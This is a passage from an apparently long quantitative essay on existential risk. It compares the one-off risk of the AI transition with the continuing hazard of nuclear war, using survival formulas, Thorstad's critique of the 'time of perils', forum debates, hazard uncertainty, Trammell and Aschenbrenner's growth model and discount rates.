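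A chance of security also makes safe AI more valuable in the long run. If the nuclear hazard lasts for ever, removing the AI risk still leaves the long-run chance of survival at zero. But if worlds saved from an AI catastrophe reach security as often as other surviving worlds do (five times in nine), making AI safe raises the chance of survival by 9.6 percentage points at 1,000 years, 7.2 at 10,000 years and 5.6 with no time limit. Ending the nuclear hazard raises it by 3.8, 25.3 and 40 points over the same periods (author's own arithmetic).

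If the transition comes in year τ, humanity has to survive until then to reach security, so the chance of reaching it falls from s to s·e^(−λτ). The total risk therefore depends on the date of the transition, which it didn't when the hazard was the same before and after.

### If the transition changes the hazard without ending it

AI might help states check that their rivals really are disarming. It might also help them find each other's nuclear submarines, which would make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose that the transition multiplies the hazard by m in the worlds that survive without security. Then

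S(T) = s + (1 − p − s)e^(−mλT)

The next table keeps the other values the same (author's own arithmetic).

| Hazard after the transition | Total risk, 1,000 years | Total risk, 10,000 years | Nuclear war overtakes AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 10.4% | 13.8% | After 28,800 years |
| Unchanged | 13.8% | 35.3% | After 2,900 years |
| Ten times higher | 35.3% | 50.0% | After 290 years |

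Total risk approaches 50% in all three rows. This limit depends on s, while m only affects how quickly the total approaches it.

Real security would presumably leave some hazard, so whether a world counts as secure depends on how far ahead one looks. Even a yearly risk of 1 in a million adds up to a large risk over a million years.

### Why the hazard might fall close to zero

Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and existential risk, thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gave seven reasons in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation would stop pandemics. Neutral countries would have the technology to withstand a nuclear winter. Small, local supply chains could recover quickly from disruption, and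 space colonies would survive a disaster on Earth. AI that shares human goals would block AI that doesn't. AI systems could also enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Only the last of these would make nuclear war much rarer. Most of the others would reduce the chance that a war ends humanity's prospects, which lowers λ just as effectively. If everyone could grow food without sunlight, a nuclear war would still be horrifying, but it would be far less likely to cause extinction.

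Shulman also expects the world to end up in some stable situation, "bouncing around until it does". Extinction and a tyranny that nobody can overthrow are stable too, so the outcome depends on which stable situation the world reaches first. Suppose a world still facing the old hazard has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance per year of reaching security and a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of catastrophe. It then has a 91% chance of reaching security before catastrophe. In the first example, this would raise humanity's long-run chance of survival from 50% to 86% (author's own arithmetic). Failing to reach security at the transition would do little harm if people were likely to reach it later.

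The strongest reason on the list is also the most worrying, because an AI system that could enforce a treaty against every government for billions of years could also enforce a dictator's orders for just as long. Building such a system might raise both s and p.

### Thorstad's case against the time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and remain there. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing the means to destroy themselves. Some learn to limit how they use those means and survive, and the rest perish. The hypothesis is important in arguments about priorities. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), for example, examines a case for prioritising existential risk that is based on it.

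The philosopher David Thorstad is the best-known critic of the time of perils hypothesis. His paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) concludes that the hypothesis is "probably false". A later version, *High risk, low reward*, claims only that it is not well supported. Thorstad mainly argues against the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He thinks this view is hard to combine with a high estimate of the risk unless the hypothesis is true.

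Even then, he argues, the dangerous period must be short and the risk afterwards must be very low. At 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, 11% of surviving ten and about one in 70,000 of surviving fifty (author's own arithmetic). Even a fall to 1% per century would leave humanity with only about 10,000 more years on average. That rate is almost exactly the 1 in 10,000 per year listed in the first table as the absence of security.

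Thorstad gives a general reason to doubt that the risk will fall. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so their reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how people will learn to manage technology faster than they invent it.

One possible explanation for a fall in risk is growing wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as a person does when growing up. Thorstad replies that Ord doesn't explain why this should happen or how it would reduce risk enough. Uniting the world would give a country with at least 5% of the world's people, such as India or China, at most twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by a factor of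 far more than twenty.

This calculation seems to underestimate the benefit of unity, at least for nuclear war. States keep nuclear weapons mainly because they fear other states. A united world would have less reason to keep them, so it could be much safer even if people cared no more about existential risk than they do now.

#### Economic growth

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes another argument with an economic model in which risk first rises and then falls as people get richer. Extra consumption matters less to rich people, who also have more to lose, so they spend more of their wealth on safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis but makes three objections.

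First, risk in the model comes from consumption, as it does with climate change. Most people who think existential risk is high worry about engineered pandemics and AI, which depend on technology. Thorstad sees no reason to expect the model's results to hold if the risk comes from technology.

He also points out that safety research can be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea.

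Lastly, the result assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. In practice, each country gets only part of the benefit from reducing a global risk and would prefer others to pay for it. Politicians who face an election every few years also have little reason to protect people who will live centuries from now.

A forum reader replied that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable, and that civilisation should be harder to destroy than an aircraft, especially when people are trying to protect it. But aircraft became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, and nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Thorstad asked the reader to write down a model in which the risk falls quickly enough.

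The history of nuclear weapons only weakly supports the idea that economic growth reduces risk. The number of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since the 1980s while the world has become much richer, but the end of the Cold War probably contributed more to that decline than wealth did.

#### Space settlement

If people lived on several planets, one disaster would be less likely to kill everyone. If two self-sufficient settlements each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing both in that century would be 1 in 10,000.

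Thorstad agrees that settling other planets would help against natural disasters, but Ord puts the existential risk from those at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine an AI system taking over the whole Earth and then failing against a few colonists on Mars. People living light years apart would be safer, but he doesn't expect that for many millennia, which is too late to keep the time of perils short.

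A forum reader thought the number of colonies could double every century, and that people on Mars would be hard to infect because they would live behind airlocks. Thorstad replied that this rate would mean more than a million colonies after twenty centuries, even though the nearest star is over four light years away. He also suggested that anyone able to infect everyone on Earth with a virus that stayed hidden until activated could probably send a few infected people to Mars.

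The same reader later argued, more convincingly, that nuclear war is a recurring risk for each colony, while AI is closer to a one-off risk, because an AI system that turned out well could resist any hostile one that came later. Space settlement might therefore do little to reduce the risk from AI but a great deal to reduce the risks that remained after a successful transition. In the forum version of his paper, Thorstad accepts that settlement would reduce the risk from nuclear war, and objects only that nuclear war is a small part of the total risk. A lower λ is what matters for someone comparing AI with nuclear war over thousands of years.

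#### AI

Thorstad doesn't offer an objection to the argument that AI could bring security. In a footnote in both versions of the paper, he mentions Bostrom's idea that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he sets it aside because it raises too many further questions. On the forum, he said that if the other arguments fail, it becomes more important to find out whether this one works.

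A successful AI transition therefore remains a possible route to security even if Thorstad is right about everything he discusses. But misuse of AI could create a continuing yearly risk, and a single entity powerful enough to provide security could itself become the catastrophe.

### How likely security has to be

Some critics say Thorstad asks for too much evidence. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. The time of perils hypothesis could then matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. Shulman makes a similar argument, but he thinks the chance of reaching a safe, stable state is above 50%. He says that someone who expects a short future would have to be more than 99% sure that humanity won't reach one.

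Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He says critics who simply give the hypothesis a nontrivial probability haven't directly answered his complaints that it is implausible to begin with and that too little evidence supports it.

In the three-outcome formula, a small s can greatly increase the expected length of humanity's future, but it makes almost no difference to which risk is larger over the next few thousand years. If p is 10%, λ is 1 in 10,000 and s is zero, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is about 0.004%. Raising s to Chappell's 1% increases that chance to about 1%, which is almost 250 times higher. However, the cumulative risk from nuclear war still exceeds the risk from AI after about 1,200 years, only 14 years later than when s is zero (author's own arithmetic).

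Forum readers also debated how plausible the hypothesis is before considering the arguments for it. One said that humanity's long survival shows that risk used to be low, so anyone who thinks it is high now already believes in a sudden rise. A later fall doesn't seem much more surprising than risk staying high forever. Another replied that if sudden changes are rare, the present level is more likely to last. Thorstad also doubts a more specific claim than that risk will fall, because he thinks the fall would have to be both soon and very large. The first reader accepted part of this but still thought it couldn't justify near certainty that the hypothesis is false. Neither argument seems to support a very high or a very low s.

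### Raising the sail

Another disagreement was over whether risks from new technology end once people have got through the transition. The main participants were Owen and the pseudonymous titotal, in the comments on *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, a forum post about another of Thorstad's papers.

Owen thought that Thorstad relied too heavily on risk per century. For example, someone on a boat has a small chance of falling overboard at any time, which is a state risk. They could also fall in while putting up the sail, but they only have to do that once. Owen thought much man-made risk was one-off in this way. Not knowing which century a one-off risk will occur in is no reason to think that the danger will last forever.

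titotal found the metaphor more confusing than helpful. Society has been changing from one condition to another throughout its history, so why should this change be the one after which risk falls? Anyone who believes that it will should argue for it directly.

Owen replied that the metaphor was never meant to prove that risk would fall, and gave a numerical example. In it, raising the sail carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and there is no other danger. Nobody knows when the attempt will come, but the chance is one in three in the next century, and 1/(3 + N) in the century after N more have passed without an attempt. The risk over the next century is then about 17%, and there is still a 0.01% chance that the catastrophe happens in the particular century that is a hundred centuries from now.

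A constant risk of 17% per century would give the same forecast for the next hundred years as Owen's example. After a hundred centuries, however, a sailor facing the constant risk would have about one chance in 80 million of still being aboard, compared with 51% in Owen's example (author's own arithmetic).

titotal then turned to nuclear weapons. Inventing them was certainly a transition, but it left a permanent danger that rises and falls with international politics. titotal saw no reason why later inventions should be different, and thought that state risk had only grown as technology developed.

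Owen agreed that nuclear risk is mainly a state risk but thought most AI risk was not. He also argued that some way of organising an advanced society might keep risk very low. If one exists, people will probably look for it and have some chance of finding it. titotal asked why such an arrangement couldn't leave a low but significant risk, such as 1%. Owen accepted that it could, but said that humanity's future would then be much shorter, so the important thing was whether there was any chance of doing better. They eventually agreed that a gradual fall in risk would have the same effect as a successful transition.

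The analyst who estimated six in a trillion suggested that even nuclear weapons look like a transition risk over a long enough period, because the area that the world's arsenals could destroy has shrunk and greater wealth has made societies better able to cope.

titotal's example is a good reason not to assume that s is close to 1 − p. The sail metaphor describes p well, but a crew can get the sail up safely and still be on a boat in rough seas. Nuclear weapons are only one example, though, and they couldn't do anything to make other dangers less likely except through fear. Advanced AI might be able to. Owen's view and titotal's are compatible if AI has a large one-off risk and also a substantial chance of leaving the nuclear hazard in place.

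### How a war could change the AI transition

A nuclear war that humanity survived could delay the AI transition by destroying chip factories, power stations and universities. The delay would expose the survivors to more years of λ, but it could give them more time to make AI safe. If safety work lowered p by 1% of its value each year, 30 extra years would reduce p from 10% to 7.4%. At Ord's estimate of the nuclear hazard, the same 30 years would add only 0.03 percentage points of risk (author's own arithmetic). But this assumes that people in a ruined economy would carry on with safety work, which seems optimistic.

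A war could also worsen the conditions in which people develop AI. Governments that had just fought would trust each other less and find it harder to agree on safety rules. They might put AI into military use before they understood it.

Finally, a war could change who controls AI. The forum commenter who considered most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons indirect was thinking partly of this. The analyst replied that there was little research on how much it matters whether a democracy or an autocracy develops advanced AI first.

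An example shows how large these effects could be. The median nuclear expert surveyed in 2024 gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Suppose that the AI transition happens in about that year, and that such a war would raise p from 10% to 15%. The 10% and 15% are invented for illustration. In general, if h is the yearly chance of war and Δ is the amount by which a war raises p, the expected increase in AI risk is

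(1 − e^(−hτ))Δ

Here the effect through AI is 5% of 5 points, or 0.25 percentage points. With Ord's estimate of λ, the direct existential risk from nuclear war over the same 20 years is 0.02 points, less than a tenth as much. The two effects would be equal if a war raised p only from 10% to 10.4%. With the superforecasters' 1% chance of war instead, the effect through AI would be 0.05 points, still two and a half times the direct risk (author's own arithmetic).

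The effect through p stops at the transition, but the direct risk can continue. If it does, it adds up to 0.25 percentage points after about 250 years. A war could also have a lasting effect by making security less likely. If it lowered s from 50% to 40% and left p unchanged, then with λ at 1 in 10,000 the chance of survival would be about 1 percentage point lower at 1,000 years, 6.3 points lower at 10,000 and eventually 10 points lower (author's own arithmetic).

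Rivalry between great powers can raise both risks even without a war. The AI race could also start a war if a government believed a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage and attacked to prevent it.

All this gives people who worry about AI a reason to care about nuclear war, but the analyst doubted that it gives them a reason to work on preventing it. The analyst argued that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best ways of preventing nuclear deaths were also the best ways of improving the future of AI. The numbers in the example support this. Eliminating every risk of nuclear war before 2045 would lower total existential risk by about 0.27 points, the same as reducing p from 10% to about 9.7%. The commenter didn't really disagree, since they had favoured spending less than 1% as much on nuclear risk as on AI.

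## Hazards that change over time or are not known

Most of the calculations so far treat the yearly hazard as a known number that stays the same for thousands of years. But arsenals and defences change, and published estimates of the nuclear hazard differ by a factor of millions. A changing hazard and an unknown one need different treatment, although both can produce the same survival curve.

Start with a hazard that changes in a known way, and write λ(t) for its value in year t. The chance of surviving T years is then

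S(T) = e^(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

H(T) is the area under the hazard curve, which plots the hazard in each year. If the hazard is constant, the area is λT, which gives the earlier formula. A one-off risk with probability p is a spike in the curve with an area of −ln(1 − p), or 0.105 if p is 10%.

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever if and only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. If the area grows without limit as the horizon gets longer, the chance of survival shrinks to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start their analysis of technology and risk from this condition. The condition fails if the hazard settles at any level above zero, however low, or if it approaches zero too slowly.

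The table compares three hazards that all start at 1 in 1,000 per year (author's own arithmetic). One stays constant. Another is 0.1/(100 + t) after t years, so it falls roughly as 1/t over long periods. The third falls exponentially, by about 1% a year.

| Horizon | Constant hazard | Hazard falling as 1/t | Hazard falling exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90.5% | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 years | 36.8% | 78.7% | 90.5% |
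| 10,000 years | 0.0045% | 63.0% | 90.5% |
| 1 million years | Almost zero | 39.8% | 90.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 90.5% |

Only the exponentially falling hazard leaves a chance of surviving for ever. The zero at the bottom of the 1/t column matters much less than the zero beside it, because survival under the 1/t hazard falls very slowly. The chance of survival halves each time the horizon becomes a thousand times longer. It takes about 10²² years to fall to 1%, while the universe is less than 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

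The chance of long-run survival can stay above zero even if the hazard falls more slowly than exponentially. A hazard of 10/(100 + t)², which starts at 1 in 1,000 and eventually falls as 1/t², has the same total area as the exponential one and the same 90.5% chance of long-run survival. In general, a hazard that falls as a power of time has a finite area if the power is greater than 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural hazards, so "survival" in their model means that humanity never destroys itself. Even a very small natural hazard that never fell would make the total area infinite. A natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 per year, the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated, would cut the million-year figure in the last column from 90.5% to about 29% (author's arithmetic).

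### A constant hazard that nobody knows

Suppose the hazard never changes, but we don't know whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million per year, and both seem equally likely. The average of the two is about 1 in 2,000, and a constant hazard of that size would give humanity a 0.7% chance of surviving 10,000 years. The true chance is 49.5%, which is the average of the survival chances under the two possible hazards.

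Suppose there are 10,000 possible worlds, half with the high hazard and half with the low one. After 10,000 years, essentially none of the 5,000 high-hazard worlds survive, but about 4,950 of the 5,000 low-hazard worlds do. Using the average hazard gives the wrong answer because it applies to every world a danger that only half of them face.

The correct method is to calculate the chance of survival under each possible hazard and then average those chances. By Jensen's inequality, this gives a higher figure than using the average hazard whenever the hazard is uncertain. The expected lifespan changes even more, from about 2,000 years at the average hazard to 500,500 years if we average the lifespans of the two kinds of world (author's own arithmetic).

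The average hazard is the right figure to use when every world goes through both the dangerous years and the quiet ones. This was true in the earlier example, where crises hardly affected the total because a few bad years averaged out with many quiet ones. Similarly, if a single world alternated each year between hazards of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, its chance of surviving 10,000 years really would be 0.7%.

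The effective hazard is the yearly chance of catastrophe averaged over the worlds that still exist. It falls as the dangerous worlds disappear (author's own arithmetic).

| Year | Chance of surviving until then | Chance that a surviving world is dangerous | Effective hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 26.9% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 5,000 | 50.1% | 0.7% | 1 in 130,000 |
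| 10,000 | 49.5% | 0.005% | 1 in 956,000 |

No world in this table becomes safer over time, but a civilisation that has lasted 5,000 years has good evidence that it was always one of the safe ones. Someone might hesitate to draw that inference because survivors will always find that they have survived. That objection doesn't affect the survival column, because the number of worlds left doesn't depend on whether anyone is there to observe it.

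The formula for a transition that might bring security includes this kind of uncertainty, since some surviving worlds end up with no hazard and others with λ. Humanity has some chance of surviving for ever if the hazard might be exactly zero, or might add up to a finite total over all time. That chance is zero if every possible hazard is constant and above zero, because even the safest worlds would eventually suffer a catastrophe.

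### The gamma distribution

Two possible values are easy to follow, but anyone unsure about λ should really consider a whole range. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which gives each positive value of λ a weight proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

Its average is a/b. For a given average, a larger a means more confidence in that average, and a small a spreads the weight over a very wide range.

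Suppose t years then pass without a catastrophe. A world with hazard λ had a chance of e^(−λt) of getting this far, so by Bayes' rule we multiply its weight by that chance. The new weight is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)λ), which is another gamma distribution with b + t in place of b. The effective hazard is therefore

a/(b + t)

and the chance of surviving T years is (b/(b + T))^a. The prior evidence acts like b years of experience, and each safe year adds one more.

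The table shows how much confidence matters when the average hazard starts at 1 in 1,000 (author's own arithmetic).

| State of knowledge | Effective hazard after 1,000 safe years | Survival, 1,000 years | Survival, 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the rate | 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| a = 10, b = 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 38.6% | 0.1% |
| a = 1, b = 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
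| a = 0.1, b = 100 | 1 in 11,000 | 78.7% | 63.0% |

The bottom row has the same survival figures as the 1/t column of the first table, because 0.1/(100 + t) is the same curve. That column could describe a world that is steadily becoming safer, or one where the danger never changes but people started out very unsure how large it was. Someone who mistakes the second world for the first might credit its institutions with reducing a risk that in fact stayed the same.

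The biologist Peter Sozou worked out the case a = 1 to explain how people and animals value delayed rewards (Sozou 1998, *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*). If you have only a 60% chance of receiving a reward by waiting for it, you should value it at 60% of what it would be worth now (Said 2018, *Hyperbolic discounting*). A known, constant hazard therefore makes the value fall exponentially with the delay. People in experiments behave as though the hazard falls as the delay gets longer, and Sozou showed that uncertainty about a constant hazard can account for this. With a = 1, the value falls as b/(b + t), which is called hyperbolic discounting.

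The economist Martin Weitzman found a related result for discount rates. If nobody knows which constant rate is right, averaging the discount factors gives an effective rate that falls towards the lowest possible rate. Anchugina and Slinko (2017) study the case in which each possible discount function is already hyperbolic, and find that the long-run rate is again below the average of the possible rates. Neither result requires people to care less about the future just because it is later. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) apply similar reasoning to promises that might not be kept, and treat the effect as additional to pure time preference (ρ here).

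### Why a war forecast is not a coin flip

The same mistake is common in discussions of nuclear war. An expert gives a 1% chance of war in the next year, and someone converts this into a 63% chance over the next century by assuming the risk stays the same every year. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an EA Forum post, argues that this treats an uncertain judgement as a known property of the world.

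We know the long-run frequency of heads for a fair coin, so we would still put the chance of heads at 50% after a million heads in a row. An expert who estimates a 1% yearly risk of war doesn't know the long-run frequency of war. If fifty years passed without one, the expert would probably lower the estimate, and a century-long forecast should allow for that.

The post compares two forecasters who both start with a 5% yearly chance of nuclear war. The one who treats that rate as certain gives a 0.6% chance of avoiding war for a century, while the one who is willing to revise it gives 17%. With inputs the author considers more realistic, the chance of war over the century is 76% by the first method and 57% by the second.

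The gamma formula nearly reproduces the 17%. With a = 1 and b = 20, the average risk starts at 5% per year, and the chance of a century without war is 20/120, or 16.7%. After 40 years without war, the yearly estimate would fall to 1.7% (author's own arithmetic).

How much to correct a forecast depends on how certain the forecaster is of it. For an estimate of 1% per year, the chance of war over a century is 63% if the rate is certain, 50% if a = 1, and 21% if a = 0.1 (author's own arithmetic). Researchers can't tell which of these an expert had in mind from a single survey answer, but they could find out by asking for the chance over one year and over a hundred.

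A reader asked how to convert a long forecast into a yearly one. The post's author suggested treating the long forecast as a noisy observation of the rate but wasn't sure how much noise to assume. A 50% chance of war over a century implies 0.69% per year if the rate is constant and known. As a rough guide, the gamma formula with a = 1 gives 1% per year now, falling to 0.5% after a century of peace (author's own arithmetic).

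The author agreed that the simple calculation works well when the forecaster has much more than a century of relevant data. The correction also hardly matters when the total risk is small. For example, at Ord's estimate of 1 in 100,000 per year, the existential risk from nuclear weapons over a century is about 0.1% with either method.

Readers who discussed extending the method to human extinction raised a more serious problem. Learning from quiet years only makes sense if later years resemble them, and over long periods the danger changes. If weapons become more destructive over time, a civilisation could grow more confident with each safe century while its real hazard was rising. When the rate is constant but unknown, it is reasonable to lower the forecast as safe years pass, but this is no reason to expect the danger itself to fall.

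### A model in which wealth buys safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer such a reason. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft, written by Aschenbrenner alone, that tied existential risk to consumption. In their joint 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend on technology, and they believe this version survives Thorstad's criticism.

In the new model, technology A determines how much people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate g. Society actually consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by doing without profitable but dangerous technologies. Consumption is therefore C = Ax. The hazard rate is

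λ(t) = cA^α x^β

where c sets the overall level of danger, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. Both α and β are positive, and β has to be greater than 1, so that each further sacrifice achieves less than the last.

The model also assumes that β is greater than α. Since x = C/A, the hazard can be written as cA^(α−β)C^β, which under this assumption falls over time whenever consumption stays constant. A society that held its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety would therefore become safer. If β were not greater than α, only a fall in consumption towards zero could save humanity. Aschenbrenner had already warned in his early draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable for some parameter values.

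Each year, a planner chooses x to maximize people's expected welfare, discounted at the rate ρ. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner sets x at 1, sacrificing no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises at the rate αg. As in the earlier draft, people eventually become rich enough that safety is worth some lost consumption. From then on, the planner lowers x, which can reduce the hazard. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that income inequality rises and then falls as an economy grows.

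Whether the hazard falls quickly enough for long-run survival depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Setting γ at 1 gives the logarithmic utility that Jones used first. If γ is greater than 1, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above a certain ceiling.

The planner balances two effects. Raising consumption by 1% brings a benefit proportional to C^(1−γ), and it does harm proportional to the hazard multiplied by v, the value of civilisation's future. So the hazard that the planner accepts is proportional to

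C^(1−γ)/v

Consumption keeps growing exponentially in all three of the following cases.

| Value of γ | Value of the future, v | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Grows in proportion to C^(1−γ) | Levels off above zero | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Grows in proportion to time | Falls as 1/t | Zero |
| Above 1 | Levels off | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

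These are the three kinds of hazard in this section's first table, and here a fact about human preferences decides between them.

#### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ = 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics. They set g and ρ at 2% per year, α at 1 and β at 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and its 75th year stands for the present. They choose the remaining values so that the hazard is about 0.1% per year today and starts to fall after about 100 years. With these values, humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself from today onwards.

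With these values, the hazard peaks at about 0.18% per year around 2049. In the long run it falls by 0.4% of its value each year, so it takes about 170 years to halve (author's own arithmetic).

The 0.1% figure comes from the Stern Review, where it was an assumption about discounting, so the 65% isn't a forecast. The figure covers every danger that people create and is a hundred times Ord's estimate for nuclear weapons alone. Lowering c also helps less than one might expect, because the planner responds by waiting longer before paying for safety. If c were ten times smaller, the peak would come about 77 years later and be lower by a factor of only about 2.2 (author's own arithmetic, with v held fixed).

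The planner needs no special concern for the distant future. At a discount rate of 2%, a loss a century away counts for only 14% as much as the same loss today. The planner buys safety mainly for people alive now and in the next few generations, and this also creates a good chance of long-run survival.

### What the result needs

The requirement that β exceed α could be easy to meet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that well-chosen spending of $400 billion over ten years would lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Spending about 0.064% of the world's consumption over the decade would thus cut the risk by about 5.4%, which implies a β of at least 87. With that value instead of 2, the hazard would eventually halve every 70 years or so (author's own arithmetic). But the estimate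 covers the first and cheapest safety measures, while the model assumes that sacrifices remain just as effective, in proportional terms, after society has made enormous ones.

The case for γ above 1 has a similar weakness. Economists estimate γ from the choices people make at today's incomes, but the model applies it to incomes many times higher. The argument also requires growth to continue, because if technology stopped advancing, the hazard would stay the same forever.

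Above all, somebody has to choose policies close to the best ones, and the simulation leaves little room for error. In the long run, the planner lets consumption grow by 0.8% per year and devotes the rest of the 2% growth to safety. Voters could easily prefer consumption growth of 1%, but the hazard would then stop falling, and the chance of surviving for ever would be zero. Above 1%, the hazard would rise (author's own arithmetic).

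The sacrifices would also become extreme. Three centuries after the peak, the planner would be giving up about 97% of possible consumption. People would still consume roughly ten times as much as at the peak, but they would know they could consume over thirty times what they do. With β at 87, the planner would by then be giving up only about a tenth of possible consumption (author's own arithmetic), which seems much easier to imagine.

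Safety policy that doesn't respond to technology can fail completely. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², a factor that shrinks as safety policy improves on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total area under the hazard curve is finite. If it grows as the 1.5th power, the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

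Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could weaken or reverse their conclusions, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's view that governments spend far too little on existential safety. Thorstad's complaint that each country would rather let others pay for safety therefore still applies to the new draft. The model assumes a single planner, so it can't show whether 200 governments would behave like one.

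In an online summary of the paper, Goff also notes that it treats technology as a single quantity, when societies can choose which technologies to develop. The paper acknowledges this, and it could work in either direction, since people could develop vaccines before ways of engineering viruses, or the reverse.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) keep the Kuznets curve in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* and also allow that new technology may reduce existing dangers. Their findings about faster growth and about risks from invention are relevant to the timing of the AI transition.

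### What happens to the crossover

When the hazard changes over time, the cumulative state risk equals a one-off risk of p once the area under the hazard curve reaches −ln(1 − p). If the total area never gets that large, there is no crossover. The crossover times for the three hazards in the first table are as follows (author's own arithmetic).

| Hazard, starting at 1 in 1,000 | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
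|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 51 years | 105 years | 693 years |
| Falling as 1/t | 67 years | 187 years | 102,000 years |
| Falling exponentially | 72 years | Never | Never |

The cumulative state risk overtakes a small one-off risk before the yearly hazard has declined much, so the three answers in the first column are similar. For a large one-off risk, the shape of the decline matters far more than the starting hazard. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the state risk would overtake a 10% one-off risk after about 70 years (author's own arithmetic), but it could never overtake one above 35%.

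A fading hazard can also make the one-off risk larger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast to develop AI. In some versions of the model, AI remains dangerous after development is complete but becomes less so as knowledge grows. One version places a quarter of the accumulated hazard in this later period. If the other three quarters amounted to a p of 10%, AI's total risk would be about 13%, and a constant nuclear hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year would take about 14,000 years to add up to the same risk, instead of 10,500 (author's own arithmetic).

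Uncertainty about a constant hazard delays the crossover too. The eight estimates of the existential hazard from nuclear weapons listed earlier range from 1 in 9,200 per year to 1 in 170 billion. If, for illustration, each is equally likely to be right, the average hazard is about 1 in 35,000 per year. The table compares the crossover at that average hazard with the correct one, found by averaging the chances of survival (author's own arithmetic).

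| One-off risk p | Crossover at the average hazard | Crossover after averaging survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,700 years | 4,000 years |
| 50% | 24,000 years | 78,000 years |
| 80% | 56,000 years | 900 million years |

When p is 10%, the average hazard gives a good enough estimate of the crossover, and the highest estimates largely determine the result. Someone who gives Sandberg and Bostrom's figure even a one-in-eight chance of being right should expect a crossover within several thousand years, although half of the estimates, taken individually, put it at more than 11,000 years. When p is 80%, the lowest estimates largely determine the crossover. Two of the eight are so low that they imply almost no risk from nuclear war even over millions of years. Together they carry a quarter of the probability, so the state risk stays near 75% until the risk under those two estimates also becomes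 significant.

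## Discount rates, and lasting versus temporary reductions in risk

Over a long enough horizon, the cumulative risk from a constant yearly hazard exceeds any one-off risk. But a fixed horizon is a crude way to decide how much the distant future matters, because a horizon of 1,000 years gives full weight to year 999 and none to year 1,001. Economists normally use a discount rate instead, which gradually lowers the weight of later years.

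Later years can count for less because of pure time preference, ρ, or because nobody may be alive to enjoy them, which depends on λ. Together these give year t a weight of e^(−(ρ+λ)t). Because ρ and λ affect the weight in the same way, they are easy to confuse.

The Stern Review's rate of 0.1% per year is the best-known example. The Review found no good ethical reason to value the welfare of future generations much below our own, except that they might never exist. In other words, Stern set ρ at about zero and λ at 0.1%. But economists usually call this part of the discount rate "pure time preference", so a reader could easily take 0.1% as Stern's value for ρ and add a separate allowance for extinction. This would count the same danger twice and, with a yearly value of v, make the future seem worth 500v instead of 1,000v (author's own arithmetic).

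Discount rates for money also include an allowance for economic growth. If people a century from now are richer, an extra pound will do less for them than for us. With consumption growing at 1.5% per year and logarithmic utility, this allowance raises Stern's rate from 0.1% to 1.6%. Their wealth is a reason not to save too much for them, but it doesn't make their lives matter less, so ρ should not include the allowance for growth.

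### Should later lives count for less?

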